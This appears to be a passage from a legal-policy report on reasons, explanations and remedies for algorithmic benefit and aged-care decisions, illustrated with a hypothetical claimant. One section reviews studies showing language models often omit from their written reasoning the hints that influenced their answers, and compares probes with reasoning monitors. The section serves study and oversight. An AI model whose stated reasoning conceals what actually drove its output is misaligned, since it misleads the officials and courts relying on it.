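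The largest of these studies tested the people who make decisions. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. Some reviews came with a SHAP explanation and some with only the model's score. No version of SHAP made the reviewers significantly more accurate, but three versions made them significantly more confident. One of these raised the odds of reporting higher confidence by 58%. A benefits official who gets such an explanation may therefore defend a wrong refusal more firmly.

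None of these studies measured whether an explanation helped someone overturn a wrong decision. Stewart (2026) comes closest in *Beyond Explanation*, a survey of 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 resolved cases where they had some access to evidence about the system, and in 1 of the 11 where they had none. Stewart concludes that people need to be able to test a system, not just receive an explanation of it, and proposes a right to run it with changed inputs.

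Those success rates are weak evidence of what access would do for an average claimant, because people with weak cases rarely get as far as court and well-funded challengers are better at obtaining evidence. One researcher classified all the cases. In borderline ones, Stewart counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, but being able to do so is also a good sign of a strong case. Stewart accepts that the figures don't show cause and effect. The proposal still makes sense for Ms K, because she could check the result of running the model without the house move, whereas the numbers in a SHAP chart depend on someone else's choice of baseline.

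### Language models and their written reasoning

Many recent language models write out their working, often called a chain of thought, before they answer, but this does not make the methods above unnecessary. The working can influence the answer, because the model produces text one small piece at a time and each piece depends on everything before it. Facts in the file can also influence the answer through the model's internal calculations, without appearing in the working.

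Researchers often use hints to test whether a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. They ask the model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. In a benefits case, the equivalent of the hint could be a house move that led the model to recommend refusal, while its written reasoning mentioned only payslips.

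Experiments differ widely on how often models disclose that a hint influenced their answers. A 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, cited in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), found that reasoning models mentioned relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight models. Only 11.8% of these cases contained no mention of the hint, but in 55.4% the mention appeared only in the reasoning text, not in the final answer. The two experiments used different models, so they don't show that disclosure has increased over time. They do give an agency a reason to save the reasoning text as well as the answer, if the vendor makes it available.

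Whether a model discloses an influence may also depend on the kind of influence. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1, which acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this carries over to benefit claims, a model might mention an obviously suspicious note in a file but not disclose that it used a house move that looked like a useful clue.

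The written working is more trustworthy when the model can't solve the task without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites studies that support this, along with newer evidence that models sometimes keep writing long after they have reached an answer. This is a problem for benefits agencies because a current model can easily check whether 1,850 is less than 2,000. It may not need to write anything down to reach a recommendation, in which case its text doesn't necessarily reflect how it got there.

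An agency can test what influenced a recommendation without trusting the draft reasons. It could remove the house move from Ms K's file, change nothing else, and run the model again. Because a language model can respond differently to the same file, the agency would need to run both versions many times. If the model recommended refusal in 80 of 100 runs with the move and 20 of 100 without it, the move clearly affected the recommendation. A draft that mentioned only her payslips would then be an unfaithful account of the recommendation.

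Researchers can also look inside a language model, often by using a probe. This is a small model that learns to detect something from the numbers the language model computes. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites a study in which probes did as well as a monitor that read all of a model's working at predicting whether the model would use a hint. Probes applied after the model had finished its working did better than the monitor.

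So the internal calculations can contain evidence that the text leaves out. But a researcher has to decide beforehand what a probe should look for, then train it on examples. A probe could indicate that Ms K's move was influencing a recommendation, but it wouldn't trace the steps from the move to the refusal. It also needs access to the model's internals, which an agency normally doesn't have if it rents the model over the internet. For now, running the model repeatedly with changed files is the more practical test.

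### The case for readable models

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions and stop trying to explain opaque ones. Evidence since then has mostly strengthened her case. An official can read Ms K's formula without choosing a baseline and can check an individual score by hand. The AP's draft guidance takes a similar position, since it would bar organisations from automating decisions with models they can't explain.

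The usual objection to readable models is that they make more mistakes than opaque ones. How many more depends on the data, so no single figure applies to every agency. There are reasons to expect only a modest loss of accuracy on ordinary administrative records. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks in their experiments on such records had learned quite simple patterns. The instability that Caraker and colleagues found also means that many different models can fit the same data almost equally well, which makes it more likely that one of them is readable. A readable model may still be less accurate than the best opaque one.

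The developer can compare an opaque model with a readable one by fitting both to the same past claims and testing them on claims that neither has seen. Suppose 500 of 10,000 test claims are overstated, and each model flags 1,000 claims for checking. The opaque model catches 400 of the overstated claims and the readable model catches 385. With the readable model, the agency would miss 15 more overstated claims, or 3% of them, but it could tell everyone it flagged exactly why, including the roughly 600 people who had done nothing wrong. That seems worthwhile for a benefits agency, though the choice would be harder if the difference were 100 claims.

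A vendor may resist making a model readable, because a formula that fits on one page is easy to copy. A readable model can also be unfair or irrelevant, as Ms K's is. And the agency doesn't need to predict anything for the refusal itself. If the payslips are right, a rule-based program that averages them will be more accurate than any model fitted to old claims.

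## Where a legal reason and a technical explanation differ

A technical explanation identifies what caused an output, whereas a legal reason justifies a decision under the criteria the law sets. A formula short enough to read shows Ms K exactly how the model calculated 0.70, but it doesn't show that the agency was entitled to refuse her claim.

To test whether a fact caused the score, someone can change only that fact and run the model again. To test whether it is a legal reason, a lawyer assumes that the fact is true and asks whether the statute then supports the refusal. Ms K's house move caused the refusal, because without it she would have scored 0.30 and received the benefit. But the move is not a legal ground for refusing her, since the benefit depends on average monthly income. An average income of 2,100 would be a sound legal ground, but it could not have caused this refusal, because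 the formula does not use average income and would give her 0.70 whether she averaged 1,850 or 2,100.

Sarid and Ben-Zvi (2023), in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, distinguish normative reasons from motivating reasons. A normative reason actually justifies an action, while a motivating reason is one the person acted on because they believed it justified the action. In their example, someone who can't digest lactose turns down a cake in the mistaken belief that it contains milk. The belief is a motivating reason, but nothing about the cake justified turning it down.

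Courts ask agencies for their motivating reasons. Sarid and Ben-Zvi point out that when the US Supreme Court reviewed a decision to put a citizenship question on the 2020 census, it looked for the considerations that had convinced the Commerce Secretary at the time, not the best available defence. The Australian requirement in *Wingfoot* to state the actual path of reasoning has the same effect. The facts and law in a statement of reasons must therefore support the outcome and be those on which someone decided.

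### Four letters to Ms K

Suppose Ms K's payslips show an average of 2,100, so the agency could lawfully refuse her. The table shows four letters it might send.

| Ground in the letter | How the agency reached the refusal | Legally adequate? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average income of 2,100, over the limit of 2,000 | An official worked out the average and applied the limit | Yes | Yes |
| Average income of 2,100, over the limit of 2,000 | Software refused the claim at 0.70, and a clerk looked at the payslips afterwards | Yes | No |
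| Uneven income and a house move, which gave a score of 0.70 | Software refused the claim at 0.70 | No | Yes |
| Two changes of job | Software refused the claim at 0.70, using a model with no data about jobs | No | No |

The letter about jobs needn't be a lie. The agency might have run its explanation software on an older version of the model.

A judge can assess whether a letter is legally adequate by reading it next to the statute. The judge needs no technical evidence to see that the house move and the jobs are irrelevant to an income test. Faithfulness is harder to assess because the two letters about income are identical, so the judge needs evidence from outside the letters to tell them apart.

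Ms K was over the income limit either way, but the unfaithful letter still matters because nobody reading it could tell that the agency refuses people without checking their income. The next claimant who scores 0.70 may earn 1,850, which is under the limit, and be refused anyway. With a letter about the score, a lawyer would at least have known what to challenge.

A court could check the agency's own records first. If a log shows that the software refused the claim on Monday and nobody opened the payslips until Thursday, the payslips can't have been the reason. If there is no log, the court could look at other claimants. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, an article on AI and American administrative law, suggests testing the stated reasons for an AI system's output against the system's behaviour in similar cases. Here, the agency could pick 50 claimants who earned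 over 2,000 but had low scores, and 50 who earned less but had high scores. If income decides claims, the agency should have refused the high earners and paid the low earners. If it did the opposite, the letter is unfaithful. The agency would probably need tax records, since it never asked low scorers for payslips, but it wouldn't need to know how the model works internally.

A court may also have to hear from people who understand the system. In the lecture *AI and Public Law*, UK Supreme Court justice Sales (2025) notes that judicial review in the UK usually relies on written evidence, with little expert testimony or cross-examination. Courts may have to allow more of both. If a system shows signs of a wider fault, Sales suggests making the authority explain how the system works, because the authority has the information. In other kinds of case, courts already draw unfavourable inferences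 when a party could have called a witness to explain something but didn't.

British courts distrust reasons that an authority produces after its decision, especially if no record from the time supports them. Sales would be somewhat more willing to accept them for automated decisions, because a system often can't supply reasons when it makes the decision. That seems right for a later account of what the model did, such as the result of rerunning it without the house move. But it would be a bad idea to accept a new legal ground, such as one based on payslips that nobody had read when the software refused the claim.

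### The comparison with officials' brains

If a letter contains good legal grounds, it may seem excessive to ask about the software at all. Nobody examines an official's brain before accepting her reasons. Olsen, Slosser and Hildebrandt (2020), in *What’s in the Box?*, develop this into an argument that agencies should have to meet the same standard whether or not they use a model. Their chapter compares Denmark, Germany, France and the UK, as well as European law. The argument runs roughly as follows:

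1. The duty to give reasons calls for a legal explanation, which connects the facts of the case to the legal basis for the decision so that the person can challenge it and a court can review it. Denmark and Germany have a general duty of this kind. France and the UK reach a similar result through particular statutes and, in the UK, case law.
2. An official can meet this duty without describing what went on in her brain, or how her upbringing and training shaped her.
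3. The mathematics inside a model is comparable to the activity in an official's brain.
4. An agency that uses a model can therefore meet the duty without explaining the mathematics, as long as it gives the legal reasons it would expect from an official.
5. This standard protects people adequately when officials decide, so there is no need for a stricter one when software is involved.

Their example is a Danish law under which municipalities compensate parents for earnings they lose by caring for a seriously ill child at home. A parent whose application fails needs to know why the municipality didn't consider the illness serious enough. Neither a scan of the caseworker's brain nor a list of the numbers in a model would help.

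Under this argument, Ms K would be entitled to more than a score. An official who wrote only "I gave this claim 0.70" would not have met the duty, so an agency can't meet it that way by using software. The argument also rightly doesn't require the agency to give her a printout of a neural network.

The third premise is the weak one. A house move isn't comparable to brain activity, even if the numbers in a network may well be. If an official had refused Ms K because she had moved, a court would want to know, and it could find out without examining the official's brain. The facts that counted against her belong with what Sarid and Ben-Zvi call motivating reasons. If the law treats officials and models alike, the agency must disclose that the move counted, even if it can leave out the model's calculations. Olsen and colleagues report that Danish law requires an explanation to be truthful. Their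 standard may therefore require agencies to find out more about the models they use than the comparison with brains suggests.

They propose to maintain the standard with an "administrative Turing test". An official and a model each draft a decision in the same case. A senior official, who doesn't know which draft is which, chooses the more convincing one and finalises it. This should improve the legal quality of the letters, but it doesn't test whether they are faithful to how the model reached its recommendation. A fluent draft about Ms K's payslips could be chosen even if her house move had led the model to recommend refusal.

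The chapter is mostly about decisions that a person signs. If the senior official reads the payslips and is persuaded by them, the reasons become her own, whatever produced the draft. The argument is much weaker if she only compares two pieces of prose, or if nobody reads the file. Slosser and Olsen, who helped write the chapter, continue to defend its position in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* (2025), where they maintain that a system can meet the legal standard even though it has no motives.

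### Questioning an official and holding her to her word

Officials aren't especially transparent either. Psychological studies suggest that people often don't know what led them to a decision and later come up with reasons that make it look rational. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* argues that critics may hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are.

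Sarid and Ben-Zvi reply that being sometimes wrong about their reasons doesn't make people inscrutable. People normally trust each other to know why they did something, and the law has ways of catching those who don't know or who lie. An American court, for example, can look beyond an agency's official record if there is strong evidence of bad faith. This reply depends partly on how well people know their own motives, and the psychological evidence weakens that part of it.

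However, the case for treating officials differently doesn't have to depend on self-knowledge. Ms K's lawyer could ask an official whether she had worked out the average before refusing the claim, and what she would have done if it had been 1,850. Her answers might conflict with the log or with her decision about Ms K's neighbour. A clerk who wrote the letter after the software had refused the claim can't answer in the same way. The clerk may give excellent reasons, but didn't make the decision. A language model could answer every question fluently, but its answers might be unrelated to what produced its earlier recommendation.

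Giving a reason also affects what an official does next. Peters argues in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* that people who give reasons for their decisions often then adjust their thoughts and actions to match those reasons. An official who tells Ms K that only income counts is under some pressure to pay the next claimant whose income is below the limit. Explanation software has no such effect on the model. Even if the agency puts "only income counts" in every letter, the formula will still add 0.40 to the score when someone with an uneven income moves house.

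But in one respect a model is easier to examine than an official. Anyone with access to the model can run it again on Ms K's claim without the house move, but an official who knows that she moved can't decide the claim again without that knowledge. The agency could also stop the model from relying on house moves by dropping them from the inputs, having the developer refit the model, and checking that another input, such as a change of bank branch, had not taken over the same role. A promise about how a model will treat people depends on the agency's ability to check and change the model, and an agency that can do neither without its vendor can't keep that promise by itself.

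### Respect for the person refused

Sarid and Ben-Zvi object to unexplained predictions partly because they may be wrong. They also think that giving someone reasons is part of treating her as a rational person who can understand and judge what the state does to her. An agency that refuses her claim because of a prediction nobody can explain fails to treat her this way, even if the prediction is correct.

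They also reject the view that describing how developers built the model is enough. They imagine an official who refuses someone a benefit and won't say why, but explains who appointed her and under which law, and shows that she takes care to avoid bias. All of this may be true and useful, but the claimant still doesn't know why she was turned down. The Dutch duty from the *AERIUS* cases to disclose choices, data and assumptions mostly produces this kind of information. It would give Ms K plenty to criticise about the model, but might leave her in much the same position as the claimant.

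Their argument covers fewer systems than it may seem. They call an algorithm inscrutable only if people can't independently verify its prediction when they receive it, and they exclude models whose workings someone can explain. Ms K's formula is therefore not inscrutable. Nor would a neural network be inscrutable if it predicted that her income was too high and an official then checked the payslips. The objection is strongest when nobody can check the prediction yet, for example when a model predicts whether someone will commit another offence on bail.

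Sarid and Ben-Zvi describe the lack of reasons as a drawback that faster and more accurate decisions may outweigh. They worry more about the cumulative effect of many unexplained decisions. The sociologist Max Weber called the modern world "disenchanted" because people believe they could find out how things work if they wanted to. Sarid and Ben-Zvi fear that public life could lose this quality if agencies often relied on predictions that nobody can explain.

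That is speculative, as they acknowledge, and many claimants already find benefit rules baffling. Still, rules that claimants don't understand are different from rules that nobody understands. Most people who received a Robodebt letter couldn't see what was wrong with it, but any welfare lawyer with a description of the averaging could.

### Asking for different reasons or different records

The EU's own institutions must give reasons that let a person see whether a decision may contain an error, and challenge it if so. In *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, Fink and Finck (2022) conclude that this duty is a useful starting point when those institutions rely on AI, but that it leaves several things unclear. They found that neither the data protection rules for EU institutions nor the AI Act, then still a draft, filled the gaps. Legislators later added a right to an explanation in article 86 of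 the Act, which fills some of them.

The EU standard would work well for Ms K's original refusal. A letter that gave only her score would fail it, because she couldn't tell whether anything had gone wrong. If the letter also gave the two facts and stated that nobody had calculated her average income, she could see the error at once, without learning about the extra 0.30. If an official relied on both the score and an incomplete set of payslips, it is as unclear as in Australia how much of the model the reasons must explain.

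Galetta and Hofmann (2023) point out in *Evolving AI-based automation* that public decisions must meet requirements of legality and accountability, however fast the technology develops. Under such requirements, a lawyer for Ms K could ask why the agency uses house moves at all, which is a much better question than why the fitting procedure produced 0.30.

Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that attention should shift from explanations to justifications. The article is about credit scoring, but the argument applies to benefits too. Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a conclusion and how they justify it to others. Methods such as LIME and SHAP concern how a conclusion was reached, and mainly serve developers. People who have been refused something need the relevant facts, the legal rules and an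 argument that connects them. Górski compares a score to an expert's opinion in court. A Polish judge isn't bound by that opinion and can't justify a judgment merely by writing that the expert decided the matter.

An honest agency could not write such a justification for refusing Ms K because of her score, since a house move gives no grounds for concluding that her income is over 2,000. Having to write one would expose the problem. A less careful agency could send the letter about her payslips instead. Górski accepts that language models can produce "seemingly convincing" justifications, and plans to support them with written rules that capture what experts know about the system. Such rules might catch a letter that misstates the law, but not necessarily one that gives a good legal ground the agency never used. Ms K should receive a justification, but someone still needs a faithful explanation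 to check it against.

Caputo, by contrast, worries that if courts demand traditional reasons for AI-assisted decisions, agencies may give plausible explanations for outputs they don't understand. Caputo would therefore add a "Model and System Dossier" to the administrative record, the file an American court uses to review an agency's decision. The dossier would document what the system does, which data it uses, how well it performs for different groups, how the agency has tested and changed it, and what can be reconstructed about individual decisions. If independent auditors had verified that the agency met set standards, courts would presume that the technical part of its decision was reasonable, though challengers could still point to specific flaws.

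The plainest entry, a description of the model's purpose, might be the most useful to Ms K. It would show that the model predicts overstated claims and doesn't measure average income. Figures for different groups might also show that the model is wrong more often about people who have moved.

Caputo would also require agencies to give notice when an update significantly changes how a system behaves. Suppose the developer refits Ms K's model and the number for a house move rises from 0.10 to 0.45. Someone with a steady income who has just moved would then score 0.65 instead of 0.30, and the agency would refuse her. The agency would in effect have changed its rule without any official deciding to do so.

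The presumption is riskier because auditors could truthfully report that the model predicts overstated claims very well, and a busy judge might take this as a reason to uphold the refusal. Caputo limits the presumption to technical matters, so the judge should still ask whether the prediction is relevant to the statute. Ms K also can't learn from a dossier why she was refused, so it should accompany a letter with reasons, not replace it.

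### Can a model's accuracy be a reason?

A high accuracy figure can mislead, so it is a weak defence for an agency that accepts it can't explain a score but argues that it doesn't have to because the model is nearly always right. The opaque model described earlier flags 1,000 of 10,000 claims and catches 400 of the 500 overstated ones. It classifies 9,300 claims correctly, which makes it 93% accurate, but treating every claim as correct would be 95% accurate. Ms K has more reason to care that only 40% of flagged claims were overstated, which doesn't make it likely that hers was.

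Suppose the agency gets a much better model, which predicts whether a claimant's average income is 2,000 or more. Of every 100 people it flags, 95 are over the limit. The agency could say that Ms K is probably over the limit too, and that 95% accuracy is better than that of most witnesses. This argument is serious because officials constantly rely on generalisations, for example that people seldom forget a second job, and they rarely know how often those are true.

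ASCL's *AI's "Black Box" Problem* argues that burdens of proof call for an assessment of the individual case, not a forecast based on a larger set of cases. That goes a little too far, since almost all evidence depends on some generalisation, but the prediction does differ from a payslip. If Ms K earned 1,850, her payslips would show it, but the model would still flag her because her irregular income and house move would be the same. The five people in every hundred who are under the limit would get the same letter as the other 95, and it would contain nothing they could correct. Robodebt's averaging at least started from people's own earnings, yet the court orders in Deanna Amato's case recorded that no probative material supported her debt.

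Sarid and Ben-Zvi consider a subtler version of the agency's argument. Some legal scholars distinguish first-order reasons, which support a decision directly, from second-order reasons, which concern whether to act on other reasons. A model's good record could be a second-order reason to trust its prediction. Agencies can sometimes rely on such reasons when they have no more facts to go on, for example if they must act quickly under uncertainty. Sarid and Ben-Zvi answer that an agency using a model does have more facts to go on, because something in the data makes one outcome more likely, and the agency acts on it without telling the person what it is. A simpler answer in Ms K's case is that the agency could ask for her payslips.

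Accuracy can still count in some decisions. It is a good reason for choosing whom to check, because selection only requires a model to be right more often than chance and not to discriminate. It can also count where a statute requires a prediction, such as whether someone is likely to reoffend. Sarid and Ben-Zvi suggest that it would be better for the law to expressly authorise the use of a model, because an official could then easily show how relying on it relates to her legal duty. Even then, accuracy wouldn't be enough. Sales would have courts consider how a system performs in actual use and how uncertain the causal link is between its inputs and its prediction. Courts would also consider whether each input has an explainable and justifiable connection to the purpose of the decision, which they can't judge from a success rate alone.

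Accuracy might also matter somewhat if payslips are missing and nobody can replace them. But suppose the official already doubts Ms K's account because her income is uneven, and doubts it more after seeing the score of 0.70. She has then counted the uneven income twice, because it is part of the reason the score is high. She can avoid this mistake only if someone has told her which facts produced the score. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* argues more generally that accurate but opaque systems can make final decisions worse when people have to work with them.

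## What courts and tribunals can order when reasons fail

An agency that gives Ms K poor reasons has broken the law, but she won't necessarily get the benefit, or even a new decision. Sometimes she can get only a letter that better explains the original decision. Most of the orders that Australian and Dutch courts can make would settle her claim without anyone examining the model.

### Better reasons or a new decision in Australia

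If the agency answers Ms K's request for reasons with only her score, a court can order an additional statement with fuller findings, evidence or reasons under section 13(7) of the ADJR Act. The Administrative Review Tribunal can also require a fuller statement for a decision it has power to review.

This is the Australian order most likely to make an agency seek an explanation from its developer, but an official can only state the reasons she had. If she relied on a score of 0.70 without knowing what had raised it, she could comply by saying so, unless a court held that her path of reasoning included the model's workings. Ms K could still use that admission to argue that the official relied on the score without knowing whether it reflected anything relevant.

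Poor reasons don't always make a decision invalid. In *Re Minister for Immigration; Ex parte Palme* (2003), the minister had cancelled a German citizen's visa on character grounds. The High Court held that a defective statement of reasons did not invalidate the cancellation, although Palme could have asked a court to compel a proper statement. The statute provided that failing to give reasons did not affect the decision's validity. By contrast, in *Dornan v Riordan* (1990), the Federal Court set aside a tribunal's ruling on payments to pharmacists because its reasons were inadequate. Much depends on whether Parliament made giving reasons part of making the decision. Under section 13, a person asks for reasons after the decision, so the usual remedy for a bad statement is a better one, and the refusal stands.

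Ms K must show a separate legal error to overturn the refusal, such as the agency's failure to consider her average income. The court can then set the refusal aside and send her claim back with directions, but it normally won't award the benefit itself. Rerunning the model would produce 0.70 again, so the ruling helps her only if it stops the agency from treating the score as decisive. Such a ruling would put pressure on the agency, because the same objection applies to everyone it refused for scoring 0.60 or more. But the agency could respond by no longer using the model for refusals, and then it would never have to explain the model.

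### Merits review

Unlike a court, the Tribunal determines the correct or preferable decision on the evidence now available, including evidence the agency never saw. It can affirm the refusal, change it, replace it with its own decision or send the claim back to the agency.

If Ms K's payslips show an average of 1,850, the Tribunal can grant the benefit. If they show 2,100, it will affirm the refusal and give her income as the reason. That reason is faithful even if the agency's letter wasn't, because the Tribunal worked out the average before deciding.

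A new decision by the Tribunal is the best remedy for most claimants, since they want the right decision more than an explanation of the wrong one. But it puts almost no pressure on the agency to explain or change its model. The Tribunal can ignore the model's score, and the Tribunal's decision doesn't bind the agency in the next case. The government, for example, continued Robodebt after losing in the Tribunal's predecessor.

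This would change somewhat if payslips were missing. If the agency wanted the Tribunal to disbelieve Ms K because of her score, it would have to persuade the members that the score was meaningful evidence. The members could give an unexplained score little weight, so the agency would have a reason to get an explanation from the developer even if nobody ordered one.

### Annulment and repair in the Netherlands

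In the Netherlands, Ms K would normally have to object to the agency first. The agency would then reconsider the whole claim and could replace its bad reasons with good ones. If it refused her again, she could appeal to the district court.

Under article 8:72 of the Awb, a court that upholds an appeal annuls the decision and, normally, its legal effects. The court can order the agency to decide again, set a deadline and attach a penalty payment. It can also replace the decision with its own ruling, so a judge satisfied that Ms K's average was 1,850 could grant the benefit.

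The same article lets the court annul a decision but leave its effects in place. Suppose the refusal letter gives only the score, and the agency produces payslips in court that show an average of 2,100. The court could annul the refusal for lack of sound reasons, and Ms K would perhaps recover her costs, but she could still be left without the benefit.

Under Article 8:51a, the court may let the agency repair a defect while the case is running, unless this could disproportionately harm others with an interest in the decision. Dutch lawyers call this the administrative loop. The court gives an interim judgment that identifies the defect and sets a time limit. The agency then supplies better reasons or a new decision, and Ms K can respond. The highest courts can also order a repair.

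Of the Dutch remedies, an interim judgment could do the most to force an explanation of the model, because the court can specify what is missing. In AERIUS I, the missing information was the choices, data and assumptions behind the software. A court could likewise ask Ms K's agency what part her house move played. But the agency could instead repair the refusal by dropping the score and relying on her payslips, and the developer would then not have to explain the model.

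Article 6:22 lets the court uphold a decision despite a legal defect if it is plausible that the defect has not disadvantaged anyone with an interest in the decision. If the original letter had relied on payslips showing 2,100 and merely failed to mention the model, a court might well apply this article. Ms K could object that the omission stopped her from finding out whether the agency had selected her unfairly. That is a disadvantage, but a judge who considers only whether she qualifies for the benefit might not count it.

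These powers are useful because it would waste everyone's time to send a claim back three times only for the agency to refuse it each time on the same payslips. But they also mean an agency loses little by leaving the model out of its letters, since it can repair the reasons for the few people who go to court and everyone else keeps the inadequate letter.

Dutch courts have stronger powers to investigate a model than to make an agency explain it to a claimant. They can demand documents and appoint their own expert. If the agency doesn't cooperate, article 8:31 lets the court draw whatever conclusions it thinks appropriate. An agency that can't get the information from its vendor therefore risks losing the case.

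### The aged-care assessment tool

All these remedies depend on someone being able to decide the case without the software. Since November 2025, Australian law has made that impossible for most decisions about how much home care the government funds for an older person.

An assessor interviews the person and enters answers about mobility, thinking and memory, daily living and wider circumstances in the Integrated Assessment Tool. Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care* describes how the tool converts the answers into scores, then applies rules that put the person in one of eight funding classes. A separate algorithm decides how urgently the person needs support. An official called an assessment delegate formally decides the classification. The Aged Care Rules 2025 (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025) allow 14 days for this decision.

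The government describes the tool as rule-based. The department told a reporter that it was a "classification algorithm" and objected to the term AI, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question*. The department said the algorithm applied section 81-10 of the Rules. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* also calls it a "rules-based algorithm".

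That is probably right about how the tool runs, but its rules came partly from data. Internal papers in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) describe a trial that began in April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments. According to Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire*, experts estimated from people's answers how much support those people would need. It is unclear whether people then wrote the scoring rules or a fitting procedure produced them. If the latter, the tool contains a learned rule that somebody later wrote down. An expert could then trace how a woman's answers put her in class 3, but might be unable to explain why one answer counts for twice as much as another.

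#### Why a reviewer had to go back to the tool

Under the Aged Care Act 2024, the delegate must classify people by the method in the Rules. In October 2025 the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing told assessors that they could override the tool only to recommend residential care or certain short-term help, such as end-of-life care. They were not to move someone from class 3 to class 4 for ongoing support at home. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a Senate inquiry heard the government had decided to remove that power before the 2024–25 budget.

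A reviewer who takes the delegate's place still can't depart from the tool's result, because the same method binds them both. Suppose the tool puts Ms K's mother in class 3, but an experienced assessor thinks she needs class 5. If the form wrongly says that the mother can shower alone, a reviewer can have the answer corrected and run the tool again. If every answer is correct, the tool will return class 3 again, however unsuitable that is. The Tribunal would have the same difficulty because it must also apply the Rules.

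The statute behind Ms K's benefit doesn't mention a score, so a letter that relies on one reveals a legal error. In her mother's aged care case, however, the Rules make the result of the calculation decisive. A letter saying "your answers produced class 3" would be faithful and give a lawful ground, but it wouldn't help her mother. Her mother would have to challenge the Rules themselves, which is much harder than challenging one decision.

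The department later let assessors reopen a completed assessment and amend it. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reports that experts in the sector called this a workaround, because assessors still couldn't overrule the result. An assessor could also be tempted to adjust the answers until the tool gives the class she thinks is right, and the file would then describe the person inaccurately.

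#### Testing and complaints

The department had planned substantial testing before deciding how far humans should keep the final say. In 2023 it asked the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the trial data. Taylor Fry did not examine the modelling and said its task did not include judging whether the system could replace a human decision-maker. It said it would be prudent to run such a system for a period without letting it determine funding. Some of the data were also sparse, with fewer than 3% of participants completing the incontinence and depression scales.

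The tool ran for more than a year before assessors could no longer override it. The department cites more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it used to change the algorithm. But Rintoul's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* reports that health officials admitted they had not consulted anyone on the final version. Aged Care Guide reports evidence to the Senate that the department never trialled the algorithm before introducing it. These accounts are compatible if the trials tested the questions and earlier scoring rules, but not the version now used to make decisions.

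By July 2026 the department had received 834 requests for internal review, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. That is well under 1% of assessments, if they continued at about the previous year's rate. The low rate is weak evidence that the results are good, because people who can't tell how the tool reached a result have little basis for disputing it.

#### The Ombudsman's findings

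After investigating complaints about the tool, the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Public information did not adequately explain how answers led to results, and the Ombudsman said the tool would remain a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. The department had also not complied with either of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations on automation.

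The department had published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, nearly a year after the tool became decisive. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet tell whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce a result. Dutch courts applied much the same test to noise calculations. A rule-based tool should pass it easily, so the department seems to have been reluctant to publish rather than technically unable to.

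The investigation showed that people couldn't check the algorithm and officials couldn't correct it. The investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong, so it doesn't show that the algorithm is bad.

#### The planned override

In June 2026, the opposition senator Anne Ruston introduced a bill to restore the assessors' override. It passed the Senate but had not passed the lower house by July. Under the bill, the tool would support professional judgement instead of replacing it. Aged Care Guide reports that the bill would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used.

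In July the government announced a narrower change of its own. Ageing Australia, which represents aged-care providers, welcomed the plan to allow human intervention where a classification or priority result is "clearly incorrect". The override has not started. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of both algorithms, which is due to report in the first half of 2027.

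The Ombudsman wants delegates to be able to substitute a decision whenever the result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. EconoTimes reports that the department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to a process for escalating complex cases. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Senate committee called in late November for immediate legislation to let assessors override the tool.

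Under the "clearly incorrect" test, a reviewer must judge the tool's result by some standard other than the tool's own method, most obviously the assessor's clinical judgement. If the tool assigns class 3 and the assessor would assign class 4, a cautious reviewer might decide that the error isn't clear enough. Under the Ombudsman's test, the reviewer could ask which class suits the person.

The department has a fair argument against a broad override, because funding is limited and assessors who can raise anyone's class may treat similar people differently. It could address much of this concern by requiring written reasons for each override and comparing them. Those records would also create more pressure to correct the algorithm than individual reviews do. If 300 of 400 overrides concerned people with dementia, the department would know to check how the algorithm classifies them.

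### The disability-support assessment

The government also plans to use an algorithm to help set people's funding in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS). The assessment is version 6 of the Instrument for the Classification and Assessment of Support Needs (I-CAN). *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reports that the tool would affect 800,000 people, and that an anonymous tip and a researcher's submission to the Senate indicate that nobody has properly validated or independently reviewed it. The tool may also legally count as a medical device, but nobody has asked the regulator to approve it.

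Little seems to be public about how the algorithm would turn an assessment into a budget, including whether it is rule-based or learned. The criticism comes from an opponent of the plan and an anonymous source, so it deserves some caution. But the government could answer most of it by publishing the calculation and the validation studies.

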